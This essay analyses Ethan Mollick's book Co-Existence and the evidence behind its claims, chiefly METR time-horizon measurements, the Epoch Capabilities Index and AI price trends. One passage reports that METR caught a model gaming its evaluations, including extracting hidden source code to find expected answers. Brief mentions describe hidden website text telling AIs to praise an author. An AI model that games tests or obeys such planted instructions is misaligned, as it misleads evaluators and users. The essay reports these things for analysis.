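# Ethan Mollick's Co-Existence: its account of AI progress and its warning about neglected risks

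## The book, its author and the terms it uses

*Co-Existence: The Next Phase of AI* is a book about living and working with artificial intelligence (AI) by Ethan Mollick, a professor of management at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. Portfolio, an imprint of Penguin Random House, published it on 20 October 2026. In his writing, Mollick mostly uses "AI" to mean large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to answer questions and write prose and software in response to requests in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind.

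The book is 240 pages long and follows Mollick's 2024 bestseller, *Co-Intelligence*. He has also made a broader case, in his newsletter and in interviews, about how fast AI is improving and which of its dangers people should discuss.

### The author

Mollick's field is entrepreneurship and innovation, and he now studies how AI affects work and education. Penguin Random House's page for *Co-Existence* (2026) lists him as an associate professor and as one of *Time*'s most influential people in AI. He is also faculty director of Wharton's Generative AI Labs, according to the introductory note to Mollick (2026), *The Next Phase of AI*. That article is an excerpt from the book, which Wharton's online magazine ran on publication day. Most of his readers probably know him from One Useful Thing, a newsletter with more than 400,000 subscribers by his publisher's count, where he tests new AI models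 and describes the results.

Introducing their recorded conversation in Topol and Mollick (2026), *Ethan Mollick on AI*, the physician Eric Topol stressed that Mollick evaluates the models independently and takes no funding from AI companies. That independence has some value in a field where many of the most outspoken commentators hold shares. Mollick is not entirely separate from the companies, though, since in Mollick (2026), *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes using a model from the AI company Anthropic "quite a bit" before the public could.

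### From *Co-Intelligence* to *Co-Existence*

*Co-Intelligence* came out on 2 April 2024. Kirkus Reviews (2024) described it as aimed mainly at chief executives and managers, and praised it for avoiding jargon. Mollick wrote it with GPT-4 in mind, the OpenAI model that led the field from early 2023 to early 2024. Working with GPT-4 meant typing a request, reading the reply, correcting it and asking again. The title fitted this way of working because a person was involved at every step.

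Mollick says he changed the title because the AI companies never meant to stop at co-intelligence. In *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, the One Useful Thing post that announced the new book in June 2026, he pointed to OpenAI's charter, which sets the goal of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That goal felt distant to him until late 2025, when the first coding agents he considered real arrived, which could take on a programming job and complete it. He expects many other fields to change as programming did.

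Mollick handed in the draft in April 2026, so the book describes AI roughly as it stood that spring. It went on sale six months later. On release day he covered developments since the draft in a newsletter post, Mollick (2026), *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, which charts progress between the two books. An AI drew the charts and corrected the title, in which he had planned to write 28 months. On 2 November the news site Axios published Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, the interview in which he complained about the attention paid to extinction.

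### The thesis and its two main ideas

*Co-Existence* is about AI that is "sometimes, but not always, better than you", according to a line from the book on the website Mollick (2026) made for it. Most work includes some parts at which AI excels and others at which it fails, and people are still best placed to find their way between the two, according to Penguin's page for *Co-Existence* (2026). On the publisher's account, AI would replace people if it were better than them at everything, and would be a minor convenience if it were worse at everything.

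Mollick calls this unevenness the **jagged frontier**, a phrase from an experiment on management consultants in which he took part. The website explains it with a map that has the tasks people find easy at the centre, harder ones further out, and a wall around everything AI does well. The wall juts out and cuts in because AI does some hard tasks well and fails at some easy ones. The site's examples of tasks inside the wall include winning a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad, a contest for the world's best young mathematicians, and writing legal briefs as good as an expensive attorney's. Its examples of tasks outside the wall are reliably counting the objects in a picture, staying consistent through a long conversation, and knowing when to answer "I don't know".

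The wall also moves outwards, faster in some places than in others, and nobody can give workers a finished map of it for their own jobs. Mollick concludes that people have to draw that map themselves by trying things.

The other main idea is **the exponential**. According to the website, AI's capabilities double every few months. The *doubling time* of a steadily growing quantity is the time it takes to double. If the doubling time is *d* months, the quantity multiplies by 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The site also says that each doubling outweighs all the progress before it, which is arithmetically correct. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles to 2, 4, 8 and 16, the last step adds 8, while all the earlier steps together add 7. On this view, if a company plans around today's tools, their capabilities will be tiny compared with what is available by the time the plan takes effect.

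"Every few months" is imprecise about both the doubling time and what is doubling. Over the 30 months between the books, a quantity would grow 32-fold if it doubled every six months and about 181-fold if it doubled every four. An exam score can't double for long, because it stops at 100 per cent. In the newsletter, Mollick relies on the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a stated chance of success, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. By his count, the time horizon doubled eight times after GPT-4's release, until METR, the organisation that measures it, could no longer do so accurately.

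The two ideas are in tension. Jaggedness leaves people a role, but steady doubling should gradually remove it unless AI's weak spots improve much more slowly than its strong ones. Mollick seems well aware of this. In the release-day post he argues that people remain badly needed even in the fields AI has mastered, because it still leaves small gaps for them to fill, but he adds "at least for now". His website places the book in a time before "true AGI", or artificial general intelligence, a much-disputed term for AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. His thesis therefore applies only for a limited time, and any estimate of how long depends on the evidence about how fast AI is improving.

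### Chatbots, agents and three ways to work with them

Suppose someone has to plan a week's holiday for six relatives, including a grandmother who can't manage stairs.

With a **chatbot**, an AI used through conversation, she guides each step. She asks for quiet towns by the sea, rejects four of the five, asks about trains to the fifth, notices that the answer doesn't account for the grandmother, and asks again. An **agent** is an AI that receives a goal and carries out many steps by itself, using tools and sometimes directing other AIs. She gives the agent the dates, the budget and the remark about stairs. It searches for houses, compares timetables, perhaps assigns restaurants to a second agent and costs to a third, and returns a plan.

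The jagged frontier is the uneven boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly, and planning a holiday can involve tasks on both sides of it. An agent might find the cheapest combination of trains across three countries in a minute, then choose a third-floor flat with no lift because it had lost track of a condition set at the start of a long exchange.

Chatbot and agent describe what the AI does. Mollick has three more terms for what the person does, the first two of which come from *Co-Intelligence*. A **centaur** divides the work with the AI. Our planner would pick the town and the house herself, because she knows what her cousins need, and leave the trains and the budget to the AI, checking its sums. A **cyborg** works on the same tasks as the AI. The planner would rewrite the AI's plan for Tuesday and have it fill out hers for Wednesday, and they would keep exchanging the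 itinerary until she could no longer say whose idea the boat trip was.

The **conjurer** is a new category in *Co-Existence*. As a conjurer, the planner delegates the whole task and judges the result. She asks for three complete plans, rejects two and tells the agent to make the third cheaper. Mollick adds the category because centaurs and cyborgs both stay involved throughout, and a person "can only be in so many loops at once". He calls conjuring the most powerful way to use AI but says it brings new risks, since people lose control over exactly what the AI does to get its results. The planner never sees the houses that the agent passed over, so she won't know if one of them was perfect.

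Mollick wrote every chapter draft himself, partly because readers expect a human author's views and partly because he thinks AI writes long texts badly. He then had several AI models check his facts and give feedback on each chapter, which is close to centaur work. For the book's website, he gave a coding agent the text, the cover and a few instructions, asked for changes, and had a site he loved within minutes. The site includes a page for AI agents that might recommend books to their users. The first draft of that page told agents to buy their human the book. One Useful Thing reports that Mollick changed this after feedback from a GPT-5.5 model that stronger agents might treat such a line as an untrusted instruction from outside. The website for his earlier book *Co-Intelligence* had carried hidden text telling AIs to praise him, which worked for a while.

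The boundaries between the three ways of working are less sharp than the names suggest. In Arnold (2026), *Mollik's centaurs, cyborgs and conjurers*, the educator Lydia Arnold sorted her own AI use into Mollick's categories. She classes dictating her views on a colleague's teaching and having AI fit them into a template as cyborg work. She classes dictating loose thoughts and having AI turn them into a professional email as conjurer work. The two tasks look nearly the same from outside, but she distinguishes them by how much control she keeps over the content. Arnold found cyborg work the hardest to describe, and suspects that students will find it the hardest to declare when a school asks how they used AI. Anyone who wants to measure a shift from one way of working to another will have the same difficulty.

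### Reception

The book sold well from the start. On 9 November Mollick thanked his readers for putting it on the *New York Times* bestseller list two weeks in a row.

Critical judgement is harder to find. On Penguin's pages, Clara Murray of the *Financial Times* calls the book "a practical and funny take" on years in which AI is "good but not that good", and *New Scientist* calls it an excellent practical guide to working with AI without giving up valuable mental abilities. The publisher chose a single sentence from each, so the quotations convey the reviewers' tone but little of their reasoning. The same pages also carry endorsements, which are meant to sell the book. Penguin's British page for *Co-Existence* leads with those of the psychologist Angela Duckworth, who says Mollick understands how to use AI better than anyone else on the planet, and Doug McMillon, the former head of Walmart.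 The economist Tyler Cowen addressed his endorsement to the AIs and asked them to show the book some love.

Independent readers have also been friendly. John Warner, who writes a weekly newsletter about reading, responded five days after publication with *Agreement on the Essential Human Capacities in the Age of AI* (2026), under the line "Me and Ethan Mollick both know what humans need." Arnold thinks the book is brilliant, though she says she is applying one of its ideas, not reviewing it. The technology writer David Sparks, who had ordered a copy in June, said in *Ethan Mollick's Next Book* that the premise matched his days, in which the tools solve a hard problem in the morning and fail at an easy one in the afternoon.

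A review on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing found Mollick's earlier book, *Co-Intelligence*, grounded and reasonable but already somewhat dated, since he had probably written it in 2023. *Co-Existence* could meet the same objection, because the field now moves faster. Less than three weeks after the book appeared, Mollick wrote that Anthropic's newest model was "almost" AGI, by which he meant an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He called it "Jagged AGI" and added that the jaggedness was no longer about simple errors or hallucinations (confident false statements). The website's examples of weakness, however, are miscounted objects and a failure to say "I don't know".

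### The claims at stake

The book, the newsletter and the Axios interview together make five claims on which evidence exists.

The claim about fast growth rests largely on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. Mollick adds that prices have collapsed and that a large number of models now beat the original GPT-4. Many of these are *open-weight models*, whose makers publish the trained parameters so anyone can run or modify the models.

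He also claims that AI's ability remains uneven. Testing this means giving AI and people the same tasks and checking who does better, starting with the book's own examples. The third claim, that people are moving from conversation to delegation, raises two questions that are easy to confuse: whether agents can finish whole tasks, and whether the person who receives the result can tell if it is good.

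Mollick expects AI to have large effects on work and schools but thinks that people can still steer them. He wants policy to favour *augmentation*, using AI to help workers do more, over *automation*, using it to do the work instead. He told Mills that AI is damaging schools but could also become a universal tutor. The best evidence on these effects comes from *randomised trials*, which assign people to groups by chance so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the treatment. Much of Mollick's evidence on companies does not come from such trials. In Mollick (2026), *The Organizational AI Gap*, he reports executives' accounts that a few tiny teams have become ten to a hundred times more productive while the companies around them have not.

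Finally, Mollick worries that talk of existential risk crowds out attention to immediate harms. *Existential risk* is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent catastrophe on that scale. *Immediate harms* are the damage AI does now or soon, such as lost jobs, weaker learning, bias and misinformation. Analytics at Wharton's *We're Focusing on the Wrong Kind of AI Apocalypse* summarises an earlier essay for *Time* in which he made a similar argument. In Mollick (2026), *The Overhang*, written a month before the book came out, he said he did not think people who fear extinction were wrong, only that a sole focus on future AIs overlooks what present ones can already do. Researchers can test experimentally whether concern about existential risk actually displaces concern about immediate harms.

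## How long a task AI can finish: the METR measurements

Mollick's case for rapid progress depends most on a chart from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. Most benchmarks report a percentage, which is hard to interpret. An accountant can't tell from a model's score of 62 per cent on an exam what work it could do for them. Percentages also stop being useful once the best models approach 100. METR's researchers wanted a unit people already understand, so they chose hours of human work.

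### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to get a thirtyfold speedup in a program that tests trades on past data. The longest take up to 30 hours.

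The researchers then recruited skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If three people needed one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long, because two is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves because they had no timed attempts for them.

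Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, working as an agent with tools, and METR marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. To summarise that decline, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve for each model, which falls in an S shape from near 100 per cent towards zero:

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

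Here *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the length of the task. For each model, *h* and *β* are the values that make the curve match its results most closely. With natural logarithms the formula simplifies to *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*). When *t* equals *h*, *t*/*h* is 1 and *p* is one half whatever *β* is, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon. The value of *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An imaginary model with *h* = 10 hours and *β* = 0.86 would succeed on 80 per cent of two-hour tasks, half of ten-hour tasks and 36 per cent of twenty-hour tasks.

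The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, and fit a straight line. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Along the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months.

### Eight doublings, but since when?

Mollick's release-day post gives two points on this chart. He writes that an AI could do a four-minute task in 2024 and 17 hours of human work in April 2026, when he turned in his draft. He correctly counts this as eight doublings, since 17 hours is 255 times four minutes and eight doublings is a factor of 256.

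The doubling time depends on when the count starts. Mollick dates the four-minute task to 2024 but counts the doublings from GPT-4's release in March 2023. From then to April 2026 is 37 months, so eight doublings average one every 4.6 months. If the count starts in April 2024, when *Co-Intelligence* came out, the same eight doublings took 24 months, or three months each.

METR's data support the earlier start. In January 2026 the organisation moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 models. METR (2026) put the original GPT-4 of March 2023 at 3.5 minutes and the November 2023 version at 3.6. GPT-4o, from May 2024, reached only five or six minutes. An AI could do a four-minute task in early 2024, but GPT-4 could already do one a year earlier. Mollick's figures therefore imply a doubling time of about four and a half months.

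METR's own estimates differ by period and by set of tasks:

| Models included | Doubling time | 95% confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 166–240 days | Kwa and colleagues |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 129–211 days | METR |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 107–161 days | METR |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | not given | METR |

The 131-day figure is 4.3 months, close to what Mollick's numbers give from GPT-4's release, and the 89-day figure is close to the three months they give from April 2024. The horizon hardly moved in GPT-4's first year and then rose quickly, so a count that starts in 2024 leaves out the slow year. Someone who thinks AI development changed permanently in 2024 could reasonably prefer the shorter figure. But the fits that gave 165 and 131 days use largely the same models, so the new tasks alone account for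 most of that drop, and a difference of a few weeks should not be given much weight.

The early doublings may also have been easier than the later ones. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models. In METR's formula, a task's difficulty for AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. When Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption, they found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore carry a model across much of that range. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nearly three of Mollick's eight doublings, those from four minutes to 30, fall in this easier range.

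### Why the measurements ran out

The last of the eight doublings ends beyond the range METR can measure reliably. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, presumably the model behind Mollick's 17 hours. The same day, it added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

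To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those; the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of failures, and a slightly different set of tasks could change it a lot. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives these figures in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and says she doesn't take the 12 hours literally.

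Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but METR has found it very expensive to build tasks and time people on them.

Cheating made the measurements even less reliable. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it caught the model exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any other public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) reported three possible horizons. If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon is 11.3 hours. If METR discards those attempts, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). If cheating counts as success, it is over 270 hours. METR considers none of these estimates robust. The problem also affects other models. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers judged at least 16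 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

The doubling time is much less sensitive to measurement error than any single model's horizon. If Opus 4.6's horizon were 5.3 hours, that would be 6.5 doublings from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in 35 months, or one every 5.4 months. If it were 66 hours, that would be 10.1 doublings, or one every 3.5 months. A twelvefold difference in the estimate for Opus 4.6 therefore changes the doubling time by only about two months.

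An independent check supports the same conclusion. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a few attempts or a guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, which would make those tasks look too short and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

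### The 17 weeks

After reporting that METR's benchmark had run out, Mollick adds that "other studies" suggest the figure might now be 17 weeks of work, or more. He doesn't name the studies. At 40 hours a week, 17 weeks is 680 hours, 40 times the 17 hours he gives for April. Reaching that figure in the six months to publication would take 5.3 more doublings, or one every 34 days. The shortest doubling time in the table above is 89 days, more than twice as long.

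The 17-week figure most likely comes from an extrapolation. When METR's chart stopped, some forecasters extended it by taking newer models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and converting them into hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticises this practice and gives the example of a reconstruction for 1 September that puts the best models at 26.7 hours with 80 per cent success. In METR's 2025 paper, horizons at 50 per cent were four to six times longer than at 80 per cent, which would make this roughly three or four working weeks. A stronger model or a steeper conversion might yield 17, but that would still be a projection from other tests, none of which included a 17-week task.

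METR has since provided a better check, in an update to its time horizon work published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes much longer tasks, and on these, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The figure Mollick passed on a month earlier was 17 weeks. The horizon is still doubling, about every 3.6 months. If it starts at 40 hours and keeps doubling at that rate, it will reach 17 weeks in early 2028.

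So 17 weeks is probably far too high for October 2026. But other forecasts have been too low. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the new rate, it would reach that in the summer of 2027. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and by early March she thought that was much too low.

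It's also unclear what a 17-week horizon would mean. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. The steps of a long task have to depend on one another, as in debugging a complicated system where each repair exposes the next fault. Most human projects that last for months also involve colleagues and a manager. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that AI could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or with none. The old suite had no tasks that involved going back and forth with a person, so its results don't show which.

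### Is the growth exponential?

Mollick has used the word "exponential" for years, which annoys some of his readers. A Substack essay, *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, attacks a post in which he used it eight times and drew exponential curves through scores on four benchmarks, all marked out of 100 per cent. On one of them, GDPval, the curve stood at 87 per cent on 5 March 2026 and doubled every 237 days. It would therefore pass 100 per cent around 21 April and reach 110 per cent by summer, but AI cannot beat human experts more than 100 per cent of the time. The essay argues that a logistic curve fits such scores better, because it rises slowly, speeds up and then levels off. It adds that Mollick once conceded on X that "technically" he meant logistic improvement.

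The critic is right about those four charts, but the essay then treats them as evidence that AI itself is improving more slowly. That doesn't follow, because scores have to level off near 100 per cent however fast the models improve. Similarly, a class's marks on a times tables test stop rising while the children are still learning mathematics.

The time horizon is the best reply, because it is measured in hours and has no upper limit. METR compared several curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. The early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to predict where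 growth will stop, but it isn't evidence that growth will continue.

The essay also raises the objection that the time horizon may grow only because companies let their models run for longer. This partly confuses two measures of time, since METR counts the hours a person would need and AI usually finishes in a fraction of them. Still, more computing does improve results. On a set of pencil puzzles that Mollick had charted, the leading model cost $8.08 per attempt and the older, weaker ones less than a dollar. If the same holds for long software tasks, users are getting more capable AI, but part of the improvement comes from spending more on each task.

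A deeper problem with the word is that the same results can look exponential on one scale and linear on another. Nguyen and Fithian's starting point is a version of METR's formula in which each model has an ability, *α*, and all the models share one slope, *β*:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

At a 50 per cent chance of success the left side is zero, so log₂ *h* = *α*/*β* and the horizon is *h* = 2^(*α*/*β*). The horizon doubles every time ability rises by *β*, so if a model family's ability rises linearly, its horizon grows exponentially.

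If *β* is 1 and tasks are measured in minutes, Mollick's numbers put GPT-4's ability at 2 (2² = 4 minutes) and the 17-hour model's at 10 (2¹⁰ = 1,024 minutes). The 17-hour model can finish tasks 256 times as long, and its ability is eight equal steps higher. The ratio of 10 to 2 is meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, as it is for temperatures in Celsius. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated abilities with their more flexible model, they got almost exactly the line on METR's chart, whose vertical axis is already logarithmic. That line can fairly be described as either exponential growth in task length or steady growth in ability.

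The website's claim that each doubling outweighs all earlier progress is true when progress is measured in hours. On the ability scale, however, the last doubling was one step out of eight. The website's further claim that everything behind you "flattens into the floor" is false on that scale.

When the time horizon doubles, people may not find the tools twice as useful. METR warns that the amount of work AI can automate doesn't double either. Even if the AI needs help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to sort out. Mollick's advice not to plan around today's tools doesn't depend on this, since eight steps in about three years is fast on either scale.

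### What a 50 per cent success rate leaves out

A 17-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model will finish any given 17-hour job half the time. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who doesn't know which kind of task she has may keep retrying one that the model will never solve.

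Most employers would also want a success rate higher than 50 per cent. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80 per cent success were four to six times shorter than at 50 per cent, though they doubled at nearly the same rate. By that ratio, a model with a 17-hour horizon at 50 per cent is 80 per cent reliable only on tasks of about three or four hours. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also discusses this gap. If success had a half-life, meaning that the chance of success halved with each fixed increase in task length, the 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of the 50 per cent one. METR measured a wider gap, so the models failed at short tasks more often than a half-life would predict.

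Even an 80 per cent success rate is too low for some work. METR's January note says that some tasks, where reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot, need success rates of 98 per cent or more to be worth automating. Nobody can measure a 99 per cent horizon with the existing tasks, because that would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves.

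METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, with complete instructions, everything needed supplied, and answers that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But models improved about as fast on the messy tasks as on the tidy ones, which suggests that messiness lowers their performance more than it slows their progress.

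METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people who are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. Kwa and colleagues also tested real repairs to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI's results matched what one would expect from the contractors' times. If that ratio held generally, 17 hours of a newcomer's work would take someone who knows the job about one to three and a half hours.

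Time horizons can be far shorter outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of tasks, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends, but while horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter. The January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

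Naam thinks the gap between tests and real work is even larger. Using figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal AI use, he calculates that the 26.7-hour reconstruction was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. That would mean horizons of 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, at 80 per cent success. Part of the gap could come from the projection, since he compares it with real use, and he acknowledges the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Even so, a horizon of minutes is hard to reconcile with one of weeks, especially at two of the companies that should know best how to use the models.

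For its November update, METR tested models on some tasks that no program can grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that companies improve their models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but much less well for choosing a research question, where it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.

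## Counts of models and the falling price of answers

Mollick's release-day post also charts how many AI models have surpassed GPT-4 and how far the price of an answer has fallen. He writes that GPT-4 led for a year and that twenty models have held the lead since, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. By his count, 180 models are now better than GPT-4 was at its release, and 19 of them can run on a modern smartphone.

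These numbers depend on how one decides that a model is "better", and Mollick does not name an index or a cut-off in his text. He most likely used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI publishes. The index fits his account of GPT-4, which led it for about a year, according to Epoch AI. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

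No single test can compare GPT-4 with today's models, because GPT-4 would have scored near zero on any test hard enough for them. The index therefore links tests through models that took more than one. Suppose model A scores 80 per cent on an old test and 20 per cent on a new one. Model B took only the old test and model C only the new one, and both scored 50 per cent. A's results show that the new test is harder, so C is probably more capable than B. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, and Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index gives the number of benchmarks as 41.

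In the formula from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope, which controls how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50 per cent when *C* equals *D*. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model at 140 should score 39 per cent and a model at 150 should score 59 per cent. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same two models should score 25 and 72 per cent. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing values that fit all the scores.

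The units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 147.1, and its GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scored 161.3. That 14-point rise in a year matches the trend Epoch AI reported this September for the best models. Progress has sped up since. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November, nearly 13 points above GPT-5.5 Pro, which was released less than seven months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied that record within days.

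When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which matches METR's estimate for models since 2023. The conversion comes from comparing the two measures, so this match isn't independent confirmation.

### How another cut-off would change the counts

Very little separates a leader from a runner-up on this index. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, has 161.00 points, just short of GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.29. Leaving out "Pro" versions would put it ahead, since the ordinary GPT-5.5 has 158.63. The claim that only three companies have led is equally fragile, because Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, has 147.10 points, exactly the same as o3. Epoch AI's scores shift slightly whenever it adds data, and such a shift could add a fourth company to Mollick's list.

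Arena, a website where users vote on which of two models answered better, would give yet another list. According to *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026), a summary of those votes by the bank MUFG, the rankings have changed dozens of times in three years, and the gap between first and tenth place is often statistically insignificant. GPT-4's long lead ended in March 2024 on Arena too, so that part of Mollick's story is well supported, much more so than the figure of twenty.

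The count of 180 includes only models that someone has tested. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results from at least four benchmarks, and it tests leading models first, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchier. Many models are untested. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected posted prices for 3,208 models and could match only 500 of them to an estimate of capability. A complete count of models better than GPT-4 might therefore be well above 180.

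Other choices would lower the count. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make some of them look better than they are. A cautious count could also include only models whose entire margin of error is above GPT-4's score. And a higher overall score doesn't make a model better at everything. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single number can rank both groups correctly on both skills, and the same is true of two models with different strengths.

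The count of 19 models that fit on a phone also depends on the phone and on how much each model is compressed. A model with eight billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but four gigabytes at four bits. A phone with eight gigabytes of memory could run only the compressed version, which may do worse than the version that was tested. The investor Tom Tunguz writes that Google's phone-sized Gemma 4 E4B matches GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, but his chart compares models only on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. I wouldn't be surprised by a count of ten or forty under different rules.

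### The price of a GPQA answer

Mollick's price chart uses GPQA, a "Google-proof" question and answer exam that he calls his old favourite benchmark. Its problems regularly stump graduate students and are meant to be hard to solve with a web search. He writes that a correct answer used to cost 30 cents in AI usage and now costs four hundredths of a cent.

The figures match those Roodman and Bye (2026) had published for Epoch AI three weeks earlier in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They looked for the cheapest way to score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, reaching that score cost an average of $0.30 per question with a model they call o3. (They probably mean the smaller o3-mini, since Epoch AI's list of models gives their date, 31 January, for o3-mini and puts o3's release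 in April.) Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question.

The 30 cents was the price of each question, whether or not the answer was correct. With a quarter of the answers wrong, each correct one cost 40 cents, and with Luna it cost about 0.05 cents. The ratio between the two prices is the same either way, so this slip doesn't affect the trend. Mollick's omission of the 75 per cent accuracy matters more, because a price per answer means little without a standard of accuracy. For example, if each question has four options, guessing costs nothing and is right a quarter of the time.

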